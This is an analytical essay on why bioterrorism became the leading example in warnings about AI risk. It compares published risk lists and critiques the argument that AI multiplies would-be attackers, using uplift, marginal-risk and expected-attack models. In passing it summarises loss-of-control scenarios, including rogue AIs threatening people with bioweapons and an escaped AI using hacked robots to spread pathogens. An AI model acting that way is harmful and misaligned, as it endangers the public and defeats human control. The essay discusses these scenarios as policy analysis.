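# Bioterrorism as the leading example in warnings about AI risk

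## What the bioterrorism example is and who uses it

The bioterrorism example is a scenario that people who warn about artificial intelligence (AI) use to show how the technology could cause a disaster. In its simplest form, someone without expert training starts a pandemic with help from an AI system. The Center for AI Safety presented this version to lay readers in mid-2023, in *AI Safety Newsletter #10*. It argued that nobody could have destroyed humanity single-handed a hundred years ago, that nuclear weapons gave a few governments that power, and that biotechnology and AI could now give it to "a much larger group of people". The press also used the example. In a sceptical article for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, Lentzos, Littlewood and colleagues (2024) quote a Vox headline that ChatGPT "could make bioterrorism horrifyingly easy".

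Bioterrorism is the deliberate release of a pathogen or toxin by a non-state actor to harm or frighten people. So far it has killed few people. The anthrax letters of 2001, the case the newsletter cites, killed five and injured 17. An engineered pandemic, one caused by a pathogen that people have made or altered, could kill far more. The example used in warnings about AI is a bioterrorist attack with the death toll of a pandemic, and most of the argument about it is over whether AI can make attacks that deadly.

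### Terms

The scenario is a case of malicious use, or misuse, in which a person deliberately uses an AI system to cause harm. The same speakers also warn of loss of control, in which an AI system that its developers and users cannot stop causes harm by pursuing aims they did not intend. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) calls such systems "rogue AIs" and treats them separately from malicious use, although it counts a person who deliberately releases an uncontrolled AI agent as a malicious user. The distinction matters in deciding what to do, because a perfectly obedient AI system would solve the control problem but would still follow a terrorist's orders. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #11* introduced malicious use in a similar way, as a danger that would remain even if developers knew how to control their systems.

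A catastrophic risk is a risk of death or damage on a very large scale, from which humanity could still recover. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of permanent, unrecoverable loss of humanity's prospects. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen, 2022) traces the second term, which comes from philosophy, to a 2002 article by Nick Bostrom. It adopts Toby Ord's later definition of an existential risk as one that threatens "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential". By either definition, a plague that killed a billion people and left the rest able to rebuild would be catastrophic but not existential. Writers do not always observe this distinction. Hendrycks and colleagues describe an engineered pandemic "killing millions, perhaps billions" and, within about a page, refer to an existential threat to humanity.

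Whether AI makes an attack more likely depends partly on uplift, which is how much an AI system increases a person's ability to complete a harmful task. Researchers measure it by giving an AI system to one group but not another and comparing their results. The Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* quotes a February 2026 paper in which Chen Bo Calvin Zhang and colleagues ask whether language models "enable humans to perform better than with internet-only resources".

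Marginal risk is the risk an AI system adds beyond what existing tools, such as internet search, already allow. In a statement to one of the Senate's forums on AI, Alexander Titus asked, "How much does AI increase risk compared to a baseline?" Without a baseline, he added, nobody can measure the risk properly. An AI system can provide uplift without adding much marginal risk. In an invented example, novices with a search engine complete 10 percent of the steps in a test, and novices with a chatbot complete 20 percent. The chatbot doubles the share of steps completed, which is real uplift, but the marginal risk of a pandemic might still be close to zero if an attacker needs all of the steps and nobody comes close to completing them.

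Some of the missing steps may require tacit knowledge, which is practical skill learned by doing and from other people that written instructions do not fully convey. Lentzos and colleagues think that acquiring the skill to work with living organisms, which are unpredictable and keep evolving, is a greater barrier to making a bioweapon than obtaining the material.

"AI" in these warnings covers two kinds of software. A large language model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, is trained on text and answers questions in ordinary language. A biological design tool is trained on biological data to predict or design molecules, proteins or genomes. *Catastrophic AI misuse*, a guide from the career advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, says language models might help novice attackers, whereas design tools could help "sophisticated actors" make a dangerous pathogen worse.

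The plain message, with its untrained attacker, is therefore mostly about chatbots, but much of the evidence people cite for it is about design tools. The *Hindustan Times* describes one such result from 2026, in which Stanford University and the Arc Institute used genome models to write complete viral genomes, and 16 of the designs became working viruses. These viruses infect bacteria, not humans, as the host of RAND's podcast *Biosecurity in the AI Era* (2026) noted before calling the result a warning sign. Skilled scientists did this work, so it is little evidence of what a novice could do.

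That gap may narrow. Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026) reports that a RAND team has been studying how AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, could reduce the expertise a bioweapon requires. If an agent could run a design tool for someone who did not understand it, the distinction between novices and experts would be much less useful.

Policy discussions often refer to open-weight models, whose trained parameters are published so that anyone can run and alter them. Semafor's *AI-assisted bioterrorism is top concern for OpenAI and Anthropic*, from November 2023, describes biological weapons as a reason that officials and AI companies repeatedly gave for caution about releasing such models.

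### The organizations

Several of the organizations that use the example are AI-safety nonprofits, whose main work is reducing severe risks from advanced AI. One of them, the Center for AI Safety, does research and writes for the public. Its web page on AI risk lists engineered pandemics first among malicious uses.

The Future of Life Institute, founded in 2014 and engaged in policy work, public outreach and grantmaking, also uses the example. *Catastrophic AI Scenarios* (Eisenpress, 2024), written for the institute's website, lists bioweapons first among the risks from bad actors, ahead of cyberattacks. Eisenpress also warned that the examples were not necessarily the most likely risks, but people tend to leave out this caveat when they repeat them.

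The Center for Humane Technology is a nonprofit co-founded by Tristan Harris, who became known for criticizing social media, notably as a driving force behind the film *The Social Dilemma*. In a podcast transcribed by The Singju Post (2026), he moves from social media to AI. He attended the Senate's first AI Insight Forum in September 2023, where he told a reporter that AI on its current path could threaten humanity's existence, according to Fox Business' *Tech ethics expert warns AI race will 'end in tragedy'*.

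The Center for AI Policy was a lobbying group. Its executive director, Jason Green-Lowe, said its mission was "to directly convince Congress to pass strong AI safety legislation". It later ran short of money and closed.

RAND is a nonprofit that researches many areas of public policy, so it is not an AI-safety nonprofit, but its Center on AI, Security, and Technology has a team for AI and biology. Steph Guerra, a leading voice there, is a biologist who previously worked on biosecurity in the White House science office and on AI evaluation at NIST, the federal standards agency. In *Newly created viruses are a warning*, Guerra (2026) calls for several layers of defense before AI-enabled bioweapons become "undeniably advanced". RAND also helps test the warnings. Homeland Security News Wire lists an analysis by RAND and the biosecurity organization SecureBio of why language models failed to help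 novices in a laboratory study.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, told a Senate subcommittee in July 2023 that AI could help otherwise unskilled people develop biological weapons, according to Reuters' *US senators express bipartisan alarm about AI, focusing on biological attack*. Anthropic develops and sells the Claude models, which gives it inside knowledge of what they can do and a commercial stake in how governments regulate them.

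Many AI researchers share the worry. In a 2023 survey of people who had published at leading AI conferences, summarized by 80,000 Hours, 73 percent of those who answered the question had substantial or extreme concern that AI would let "dangerous groups make powerful tools (e.g. engineered viruses)". More were concerned about false information (86 percent) and the manipulation of public opinion (79 percent). I would not rely heavily on the 73 percent, because the surveyors chose engineered viruses as the example, and the answers don't show whether respondents feared a pandemic or dangerous tools in general.

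### Before ChatGPT

AI and engineered pandemics appeared together in print long before chatbots could answer questions about either. Bostrom's 2002 article helped start an academic field that treated threats to the whole species as one subject, and Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen list the books that followed, by Martin Rees, Richard Posner and others. By 2020, when Ord summarized the field in *The Precipice*, the standard sources of risk were natural disasters such as asteroids, nuclear weapons, biological risks (including pandemics and biotechnology), environmental damage, unaligned AI and risks not yet identified. Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe from unaligned AI at one in ten over the coming century, among the largest shares of the total risk.

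Biology and AI had separate entries on that list, however. The AI entry was for "unaligned" AI, meaning AI whose values differ from those of humanity, and the fear was of the AI itself. In the bioterrorism example, AI adds to the biological risk. This makes it what Ord calls a risk factor, something that may not be an existential risk itself but makes an existential catastrophe more likely. A few months before ChatGPT came out, Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen argued that existing and near-term AI could already be a risk factor, though they concentrated on shifts in power and on the security of information. In a 2020 paper that 80,000 Hours cites, O'Brien and Nelson thought that AI might lower some of the barriers for a malicious actor trying to design a pathogen.

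The two subjects also shared people and money, most clearly at the Future of Life Institute. Its *About us* page includes AI, biotechnology and nuclear technology in its mission. The institute has since funded a report on AI and biology from the Federation of American Scientists (2026), a policy organization that scientists founded in 1945 in response to the atomic bomb. The federation's earlier announcement, *FAS Receives $1.5 Million Grant on The Artificial Intelligence / Global Risk Nexus*, describes a wider program on AI and global risk with the same funder. These ties don't make the argument wrong, but they help explain why people who needed a concrete example of an AI disaster in 2023 already had this one.

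### From 2022 to 2026

The main events, in order:

- 2022: Researchers showed that a drug-discovery model could propose toxic molecules. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November.
- 2023: OpenAI published a safety document for its GPT-4 model that discussed biological risks. The Center for AI Safety issued a one-sentence statement on extinction that mentioned pandemics, and a classroom exercise at MIT had students question chatbots about pandemic pathogens. Amodei testified in July. In the autumn the White House issued an executive order on AI, Vice President Kamala Harris spoke of "AI-formulated bioweapons", and Britain hosted a summit on AI safety.
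- 2024: Doubts got a fuller hearing. CNAS (2024), a Washington think tank, judged that attackers with better AI tools would still face "significant hurdles" that people often underrate. In December a research review found no immediate risk from current models, according to *How to solve AI biosecurity*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum.
- 2025: By April, the same essay says, OpenAI had concluded that its models were approaching its "high risk" level for biology. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July included investment in biosecurity, which CSIS's *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism* welcomed. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security gave testimony on AI and biology in December.
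- February to September 2026: The International AI Safety Report, by about 100 experts, had a section on biological and chemical risks, and *Biological risk and the AI capability shift* (2026) described a fundamental change within a year. RAND published its biosecurity strategy in August. In September Anthropic disclosed five cases in which users had hidden their countries while asking Claude for help with enhancing pathogens or toxins, as Kaelber (2026), in *How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses*, recounts.
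- Autumn 2026: Britain announced an AI Biosecurity Lab on October 24. The Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026) puts its backing at up to £300 million, of which, per Engadget's *The UK is investing $134 million into an AI Biosecurity Lab*, £200 million is model credits from OpenAI and Anthropic. The United States imposed new rules on orders of synthetic DNA.

The warning has changed less than the events around it. In September 2026, *Experts warn of threats of AI bioterrorism* (Chivers, 2026) reported a warning that could have been made in 2023, from a Google DeepMind researcher who said that the information AI uses to make a vaccine can also "create a bioweapon".

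Establishing how prominent the example is among everything these organizations warn about requires a count, rather than a few headlines. Whether its argument holds is harder to establish, because that requires evidence about attackers as well as about AI. It is also unclear why the example persuades lawmakers and the public so well when bioterrorism has been so rare. If it does persuade them, it may have drawbacks. One possible drawback is crowding out, in which emphasis on one risk reduces the attention, money or rules that other risks would otherwise have received. In 2024, Lentzos and colleagues feared something close to this, a focus on AI and bioweapons so narrow that it "loses sight of other risks and opportunities".

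## Where bioterrorism stands in published lists of AI risks

Bioterrorism's prominence in lists of AI risks depends on the measure used. A risk can come first in a list, fill the most pages, have its own fictional story, or supply the first concrete example. It can rank high on one of these measures and low on another. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) puts biological and chemical risks last among four kinds of misuse but gives them seven pages, as many as any of the other three.

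### *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*

Hendrycks and colleagues released the *Overview* in June 2023, and later lists borrow its structure, story or wording. The *Overview* sorts AI catastrophes by cause into malicious use, AI races, organizational risks and rogue AIs, in that order. In an AI race, competition pushes companies or armies to deploy unsafe systems. Organizational risks are accidents, such as a company leaking its own model. Bioterrorism is the first hazard under malicious use, ahead of the deliberate release of uncontrolled AI agents, AI propaganda and the concentration of power.

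The paper uses "imagery, stories, and a simplified style" to reach a wide audience. Its authors normally write for AI researchers, as they explain in a footnote.

The malicious-use section opens with an attack on the Tokyo subway on March 20, 1995, when five men boarded trains and dropped bags of liquid that began to vaporize. Hendrycks and colleagues put the toll at 13 dead and 5,800 seriously injured, and they say that Aum Shinrikyo, the cult responsible, wanted to bring about the end of the world. The liquid was sarin, a nerve agent, which does not multiply in its victims and start an epidemic. The attack therefore shows that some people want to kill on a huge scale, but it is poor evidence about pandemics.

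In their pages on bioterrorism, Hendrycks and colleagues argue that AI could multiply the number of people able to make a pathogen, that non-state actors may be a bigger danger than governments, and that attackers have the advantage because an outbreak can spread around the world before anyone mounts a defense. They also describe the 2022 experiment with a drug-discovery model.

The story later in the section is deliberately vague so that it does not inspire an attack. A biotechnology startup builds an AI model that can design cures and shares it with approved researchers. Within weeks, the full model leaks onto the internet. An extremist group has tried for years to engineer a lethal virus but has lacked the expertise. The leaked model designs the virus and explains how to make it. The virus spreads undetected for months and kills millions of people, and it may never be contained.

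This fictional scenario differs somewhat from the usual warning, which is about a novice with a chatbot. Its attackers are an organized group whose attempts have failed for years, and they use a specialized biological model that is both a design tool and a chatbot. They get the model through a leak, so the story is partly about how well companies protect their models.

The last hazard in the section is concentration of power, which could result from efforts to stop terrorists. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that governments might resort to intense surveillance and keep AI in the hands of a trusted few, and that this could entrench a totalitarian regime. They call this "top-down" misuse, as opposed to "bottom-up" misuse by citizens. Their recommendations try to guard against both by limiting access to dangerous models and keeping monitoring to the minimum needed. Citing only the paper's bioterrorism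 example leaves out the top-down risk, which is important because a permanent dictatorship would count as an existential catastrophe and the plague in the story probably would not.

Malicious use is the shortest of the four categories, at about seven pages, compared with twelve for the AI race and nine each for organizational risks and rogue AIs. Bioterrorism gets less than two pages, about the same as propaganda. It is the only misuse hazard with a story, but the paper has four other stories, about automated warfare, an automated economy, a company with a weak safety culture, and an AI that turns on its developers.

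But biology comes up more often than the headings suggest, and it appears under all four causes. In the chapter on the AI race, Hendrycks and colleagues imagine military leaders who accept a 10 percent chance of leaking a deadly pathogen in order to automate bioweapons research. The story about weak safety culture ends with terrorists using a model to steal nuclear and biological secrets. Rogue AIs could also threaten humanity with bioweapons to stop people from acting against them.

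### Later lists

Hendrycks reused this structure for the first chapter of a university textbook, *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics, and Society* (2025). Bioterrorism is again the first hazard. It gets two pages in a book of nearly 500, and no other heading in the table of contents mentions bioterrorism or pandemics. The *Malicious Use* page on the book's website has three review questions, none of them about the concentration of power. One asks for two ways that AI could help someone create bioweapons, and the others cover disinformation and people who might release rogue AIs for ideological reasons.

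The Center for AI Safety also condensed the paper to make it more accessible. Its *Risks from AI Overview Summary* still lists engineered pandemics as the first example of malicious use. Such summaries probably help spread the example, since many readers will remember only the first item.

Two years after the *Overview*, its lead author, Hendrycks, wrote *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) for people who work on national security. His co-authors were Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, who founded the data company Scale AI. The paper groups the risks differently, into three threats: rival states, terrorists and AI systems that escape control. Terrorism is the second threat, and bioterrorism comes first within it, before cyberattacks on power grids and water systems. Each threat has about two pages, and bioterrorism has three paragraphs.

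Those paragraphs also cite the Tokyo attack, which the *Overview* used to introduce malicious use in general. Here Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang use the attack, which was chemical, as direct support for the claim that AI lowers the barriers to bioterrorism, and they go on to argue that with AI "similar groups could achieve far more devastating results".

"Superintelligence Strategy" groups biology and infrastructure together on the grounds that attackers have the advantage in both. Cures take longer to develop than new pathogens, and utilities may leave software unpatched for years or decades. The paper therefore proposes a nonproliferation policy like the one for nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. Governments would track advanced AI chips, companies would protect their models from theft, and developers would block malicious requests much as DNA suppliers screen their orders.

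Bioweapons also appear under loss of control, in a scenario where an escaped AI system hacks humanoid robots and uses them to spread several pathogens at once. The disaster is much the same as in bioterrorism, but no terrorist is involved, so it would be wrong to count this scenario as a warning about misuse.

On the Future of Life Institute's scenarios page, Eisenpress lists bioweapons first and gives them about twice as many words as cyberattacks, but only about as many as rogue AI. The institute's own fiction covers other dangers, with an eight-minute film about AI in nuclear command and a scenario in which people gradually lose control of politics and the economy. Eisenpress refers readers to page 11 of the *Overview* for a story about bioterrorism.

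80,000 Hours opens its guide to AI misuse with the first nuclear test, in July 1945, then lists bioweapons first among the weapons AI might help create and gives them about three times as much space as cyberweapons. The guide covers only misuse, so it doesn't rank bioweapons against loss of control. 80,000 Hours worries most about bioweapons, but thinks terrorists and rogue states are less likely than large companies and powerful governments to have AI that can create new weapons of mass destruction.

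*The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025), a textbook chapter from the French Center for AI Safety, divides AI risks into misuse, misalignment (AI systems pursuing the wrong goals) and systemic risks. Biology comes first among the four misuse risks but takes up only three pages. Cyberattacks also take up three, autonomous weapons six, and attacks on AI systems themselves eight.

The *International AI Safety Report* has the broadest backing of these documents. It grew out of the 2023 summit in Britain, and more than 30 countries and international organizations nominated experts to advise on it. Bengio and colleagues also put malicious use first, ahead of malfunctions and systemic risks, but within that category they start with AI-generated content and crime, followed by manipulation, cyberattacks, and finally biological and chemical risks. The 2026 edition is narrower than the 2025 one,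 which also covered bias, environmental impacts, privacy and copyright. With those subjects gone, each remaining risk makes up a larger share of the headings, so biology could look more prominent in the 2026 edition even if concern about it had not grown.

### Four measures of prominence

The table compares six of these documents. The last column shows whether the first concrete case in the discussion of misuse is biological.

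| Document | Place in the list | Length | Own story about bioterrorism | Biological case first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* | Misuse first of four categories; bioterrorism first of four hazards | Under 2 of about 37 pages on the four categories | Yes, the leaked model | No, a nerve-agent attack |
| *Superintelligence Strategy* | Terrorism second of three threats; bioterrorism first within it | Three paragraphs in about 6 pages on threats | No, only a sketch under loss of control | No, the same nerve-agent attack |
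| Eisenpress | Bad actors first of three types; bioweapons first of two examples | About twice as long as cyberattacks | No, a pointer to the *Overview* | Yes, a warning to Congress |
| 80,000 Hours | Bioweapons first of three kinds of weapon | Longest of the three | No | No, the 1945 nuclear test |
| Grey and Segerie | Misuse first of three causes; biology first of four risks | 3 of 20 pages on misuse | No | No, a rock, a bomb and a nuclear weapon come earlier |
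| Bengio and colleagues | Misuse first of three categories; biology and chemistry last of four risks | 7 of 26 pages on misuse | None among the headings | No, scams and fraud |

Bioterrorism comes first among the misuses of AI in five of the six documents, which is the strongest support for calling it the leading example. The evidence from length is more mixed. 80,000 Hours gives biology the most space, but the *Overview* and Grey and Segerie's chapter give it only a modest share. Only one document has its own story about bioterrorism.

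The last column gives the least support for calling bioterrorism the leading example. Writers who list bioweapons first still tend to open with nerve agents or nuclear weapons, presumably because those have killed people and an AI-assisted pandemic has not happened. Eisenpress is the exception, but his opening warning is a prediction, and the experiment he describes next produced toxic chemicals rather than pathogens.

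The finding about order also depends heavily on which documents are included. Without the *International AI Safety Report*, all the lists would put bioterrorism first. With more lists from governments or academics, those that put it first might well be the exception. The five lists that agree are also not independent. Hendrycks is the lead author of two, and Eisenpress recommends one of them as further reading. Grey and Segerie repeat almost word for word the *Overview*'s warning that malicious actors with AI are "one of the most severe threats humanity will face in the coming decades". It would be safer to treat the five as variations on one influential view.

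All six lists include biological weapons as a serious way to misuse AI, even the one that ranks them last.

### Lists in which biology is minor or absent

Some well-known classifications of AI risk have no category for biology. Remco Zwetsloot and Allan Dafoe, as Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen summarize them, divide AI risks into misuse, accidents and structural risks. An accident results from a fault or oversight, and a structural risk arises when a system "shapes the broader environment in ways that could be disruptive or harmful". Bioterrorism would be one of many kinds of misuse, alongside fraud. A pandemic could also fit either of the other categories, for example if an AI error caused a laboratory leak, or if an AI arms race led governments to resume making bioweapons.

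*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) is closer to the later lists in subject, since it is entirely about people who use AI to do harm. Its three domains are digital, physical and political security, and biology is not one of them. Misuse was then a fairly new topic for people who worried about AI. The report said that nobody had yet analyzed the topic comprehensively, and it contrasted its work with AI safety research, which dealt with unintended harm.

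Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen asked how changes that AI was already causing might worsen known threats to humanity, including pandemics. The first mechanism they describe for pandemics is misinformation rather than terrorism. During COVID-19, false claims about the disease and vaccines spread on social media, where AI systems choose much of what people see. If the public trusts health authorities even less next time, a pandemic could kill more people, whatever its origin. They then discuss engineered pathogens, a danger they call "admittedly speculative", and add that international rivalry might lead states to develop bioweapons.

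These three schemes are weaker evidence against the bioterrorism example because they all predate ChatGPT, when it wasn't yet possible to know how well chatbots would soon answer questions about biology. They still show that bioterrorism did not have to become the leading example, and that AI could make pandemics worse in ways that don't involve terrorists.

Recent lists vary too. Chin (2025) reviewed many of them in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* and judged their coverage and categories "fairly subjective". One list sorts the dangers into misalignment, single points of failure and overreliance, and another into decisive and accumulative risks. Official documents also differ. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI names chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks as one of four systemic risks. A Chinese framework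 divides the risks of AI applications into cyberspace, real-world, cognitive and ethical ones, and an American framework does not prescribe particular risks.

The MIT AI Risk Repository is a large database of risks from many published frameworks, so it should be less sensitive to any one author's choices. Grey and Segerie put the number of risks at more than 1,600. They say its creators, Slattery and colleagues, classify each risk by whether a person or an AI system causes the harm, whether the harm arises during development or after deployment, and whether anyone intends it.

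Those questions are useful for comparing causes, but they can't show how prominent weapons are. An AI-assisted bioterrorist attack and a deepfake scam would both be labeled "human", "after deployment" and "intentional". Measuring how often weapons and mass harm appear requires a count by subject, but even that would show only how many frameworks mention weapons, not how much emphasis weapons receive. It would also count a borrowed entry as a new judgment. Grey and Segerie also note that many of the 1,600 risks do not fit neatly into a single category.

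The 2023 survey of AI researchers that 80,000 Hours cites covered eleven scenarios. Dangerous groups making tools such as engineered viruses tied for third place with authoritarian rulers using AI to control their populations, just ahead of worsening economic inequality. The surveyors cautioned that they could not tell whether researchers rated a scenario highly because it seemed likely or because it would be very bad.

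### The reasons authors give

80,000 Hours is more concerned about bioweapons than about any other new destructive technology, and it gives the clearest reason for putting them first. Pathogens can infect people, replicate and spread, often before anyone notices, and an engineered one could be worse than anything in nature. Cyberattacks rank lower because its writers doubt that these could cause human extinction on their own, though an attacker might use one to gain access to nuclear or biological weapons. The ranking is based on how bad the worst case could be, so bioterrorism can come first even if it is unlikely.

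Grey and Segerie also stress that pathogens copy themselves, and they cite estimates that a vaccine could cost about ten thousand times as much as the virus it protects against. The comparison is a little unfair, because a vaccine maker has to prove that the product is safe and effective and an attacker does not. But defenders do have to bear that expense, so the basic point about cost still holds.

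Eisenpress instead chose cases where, in his view, "the danger is already visible". This criterion favors risks that have been strikingly demonstrated, whether or not they are the most probable or deadly.

Chin lists chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks first of six, and includes them because leading AI developers typically test their models for these dangers, as they do for offensive cyber abilities and signs of sudden loss of control. This is a sensible reason to study the three, but weak evidence that they are the most important. Companies may test for bioweapons partly because bioweapons were on earlier lists, in which case the lists and the tests would each be based partly on the other.

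Other explanations deal mainly with which risks to include, not how to order them. In his textbook, Hendrycks leaves out many present harms, such as misinformation and privacy breaches, because he says other authors already cover them well. He concentrates on new, large-scale and sometimes irreversible threats for which society is unprepared. Bengio and colleagues likewise narrowed their report to risks at the frontier of AI, partly to avoid duplicating the work of a United Nations panel. Lists that follow either rule will tend to include engineered pandemics, but not necessarily at the top.

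The introduction to the *Overview* does not rank its four categories. Hendrycks and colleagues present them as a way to organize the subject, and say that some of the outcomes they describe are more likely than others without saying which. They do call the mechanisms in the rogue AI chapter more speculative than those in earlier chapters. That is consistent with putting malicious use first because a general reader would find its dangers easiest to believe, but they may also have chosen the order for convenience.

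## The argument that AI multiplies the number of possible attackers

The *Overview*'s case for fearing AI-assisted bioterrorism is mostly about how many people could carry out an attack. Hendrycks and colleagues do not number their premises, but there are five:

1. Pathogens spread by themselves, so a single release could reach the whole world.
2. Attack is easier than defense.
3. Few people can now make a pathogen that could cause a pandemic. The *Overview* puts the number at 30,000.
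4. AI will enlarge this group by orders of magnitude, meaning tenfold, a hundredfold or more.
5. The chance of an engineered pandemic is "proportional to the number of people with the skills and access to the technology".

If all five are true, AI raises the chance of an engineered pandemic by orders of magnitude as well. Hendrycks and colleagues also think AI could help design deadlier pathogens, but that is a separate argument, about how many people each attack would kill.

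The premise that pathogens spread by themselves is true only of contagious ones. Kevin Esvelt, the biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) who supplied the figure of 30,000, makes this point in *How to Prevent the Next Pandemic*, an interview with the magazine *Asterisk*. He says an anthrax attack is "more like a chemical weapon" because it does not use biology's ability to copy itself. The anthrax letters of 2001 are therefore not a precedent for the attack that Hendrycks and colleagues have in mind.

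### The argument as a formula

The claim about numbers is easier to test as a formula:

Expected attacks per year = N × q × s

Here N is the number of capable people, q is the chance that any one of them tries in a given year, and s is the chance that a try succeeds.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that there are 30,000 experts (N), that each has a one-in-a-million chance of attempting an attack in a given year (q), and that one attempt in ten succeeds (s). The rate is then 0.003 successful attacks a year, or about one every 330 years. If AI assistance adds 270,000 novices who try and succeed as often as the experts, the rate rises tenfold to 0.03, or about one every 33 years. But if only one in a thousand of the novices' attempts succeeds, they add just 0.00027 attacks a year, which raises the risk by 9 percent even though the group is ten times as large.

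So the conclusion depends on how well novices perform with AI assistance. Hendrycks and colleagues assume that these novices will have "the required skills", which makes them as good as the experts by definition, but whether AI can make novices that good is disputed.

By the same formula, skeptics cannot dismiss the argument just by showing that novices are much less likely to succeed than experts. Novices have to be less likely to succeed by a larger factor than the one by which they outnumber experts. With nine novices for every expert, the novices double the total risk once their chance of success reaches a ninth of an expert's, about 0.011 in this example, so they could fail 98 times out of 100 and still add a great deal to the risk.

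### Where the 30,000 comes from

Hendrycks and colleagues took the figure from *Delay, Detect, Defend* (Esvelt, 2022), a paper for the Geneva Centre for Security Policy. Esvelt started with the roughly 2,500 doctorates in virology that American universities had awarded in 20 years. He judged that at least three times as many scientists in more common fields, such as bioengineering, had the same ability, and that the United States trained about a third of such scientists worldwide. That gives about 10,000 people trained in the United States and 30,000 worldwide.

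A year earlier, Esvelt had estimated a much smaller number. *Pandemic virus prediction and the proliferation of accessible weapons of mass destruction* (Esvelt, 2021), his testimony to a House subcommittee, starts with the more than two million people who had earned relevant doctorates over 30 years. He assumed that one in twenty had any suitable laboratory training and that one in twenty of those was skilled enough, which leaves about 5,000. He presented these fractions as cautious assumptions and had not measured them. Using one in eight both times would have given about 31,000. Neither estimate includes technicians and students, whose numbers he thought might be comparable.

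The two estimates differ in what they count, which is a bigger problem than a sixfold difference between rough figures. Esvelt's 30,000 are people who could assemble a known virus by following published instructions, and in the *Asterisk* interview he gives influenza as the example. Hendrycks and colleagues describe them as people able "to create new pathogens", a harder task that Esvelt did not say they could do.

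He also did not think they could start a pandemic. In 2022 he wrote that nobody yet knew of a credible virus that would cause a new one, and he testified that no actors had access to a credible pandemic weapon. He thought the obstacle was not knowing which virus to make. He was arguing mainly against government programs to identify such viruses, because he expected that publishing even one would give thousands of people access to it at once.

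A chatbot that taught laboratory skills to 270,000 novices would enlarge the group of people with those skills, but they still wouldn't know which virus could cause a pandemic. An AI system that identified such a virus would make the existing experts dangerous even if it never helped a novice. Esvelt's own reasoning therefore supports worrying about biological design tools more than about chatbots, at least as long as nobody publishes such a virus.

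Esvelt also expected the group to grow without AI. By his account, a typical advance from a leading laboratory takes about five years to become feasible for undergraduates and 12 or 13 for high school students. Part of any future increase in N would therefore have happened anyway, and only the rest counts as marginal risk from AI.

People have predicted this kind of spread before. The 2014 article *Synthetic Biology and Biosecurity* quotes a 2003 claim that "the home molecular laboratory is not far off" and a 2008 one about a world in which people of average intelligence create new organisms in the garage. Those warnings were about synthetic biology rather than AI, but the premise was the same. The predictions may yet come true, and AI tutoring might succeed where cheaper equipment did not. Still, the earlier predictions are a reason to ask for evidence of what novices can do before using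 the number of novices to estimate the number of possible attackers.

### Attack and defense

Hendrycks and colleagues illustrate the attacker's advantage with the omicron variant of COVID-19, which infected a quarter of the United States and half of Europe within 100 days of its detection. This example also comes from Esvelt, who explains the reasoning more fully. Moderna designed its COVID-19 vaccine in less than two days, but testing, manufacturing and distributing the doses took much longer, and a fast-moving virus can infect most people before that work is finished. Releasing several viruses at once would make defense harder still.

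Esvelt's account suggests that using AI to design vaccines faster would not help defenders much, since design already takes days and everything after it takes months. For AI to help defenders as much as it helps attackers, it would have to speed up trials and manufacturing as well.

But Esvelt thinks defenders could succeed, mainly through physical protection. He proposes comfortable respirators for essential workers and indoor lights that destroy germs in the air. The lights appear to be harmless to people, although he says they still need thorough safety studies. He would also monitor for any genetic sequence whose frequency is growing exponentially, which could reveal a threat nobody had seen before. He estimates that all this would cost a tiny fraction of existing defense budgets. If he is right, the attacker's advantage comes from a failure to prepare, and governments could remove much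 of it whether or not AI improves.

None of this appears in N × q × s, which gives the number of attacks, not deaths. Multiplying by d, the average number of deaths per successful attack, gives expected deaths. Respirators and germ-killing lights reduce d, while measures that stop an attacker earlier, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA, reduce s. If AI doubled N and better protection halved d, expected deaths would stay the same.

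There is little evidence so far on whether AI will strengthen defense. *When is it important that open-weight models aren’t released?*, a forum essay written shortly after Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in 2025, raises the possibility that far more capable AI systems will one day create defenses good enough to remove the risk. This is speculation about the long run, and the essay assumes no such help in the meantime.

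### Whether newcomers would resemble the experts

Risk grows in proportion to the number of possible attackers only if newcomers are as likely as experts to try and as likely to succeed. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) replaces this assumption with separate estimates for different kinds of people. Luca Righetti, who works at GovAI, a nonprofit that studies how to govern AI, wanted to know what a laboratory test result would imply for the yearly risk of an attack. He considered only individuals and very small groups who use an engineered virus to start an epidemic.

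His model multiplies six quantities:

- the number of people with a given level of education and enough money
- the share of them who could make a virus in a laboratory
- the share of those who would also overcome real-world obstacles, such as the police
- the yearly chance that such a person tries
- the chance that the attack grows into an epidemic that kills at least 10,000 people
- the number of deaths if it does

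The first three multiply to give N, the next is q, and the chance of an epidemic does the work of s. These are his central assumptions for the groups, before and after a hypothetical advance in AI:

| | Biology PhDs with laboratory training | Science and engineering graduates | Others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| Could make a virus, before | 20% | 1% | 0.1% |
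| Could make a virus, after | 40% | 11% | 1% |
| Capable people who try each year, before | 0.3 per million | 0.03 per million | 0.01 per million |
| Capable people who try each year, after | 0.3 per million | 0.06 per million | 0.02 per million |

Righetti supposes an advance that a trial could detect, in which AI enables an additional 10 percent of science and engineering graduates to make a virus as complex as influenza and experts judge AI-assisted attack plans "satisfactory". He does not claim that any model has reached this point.

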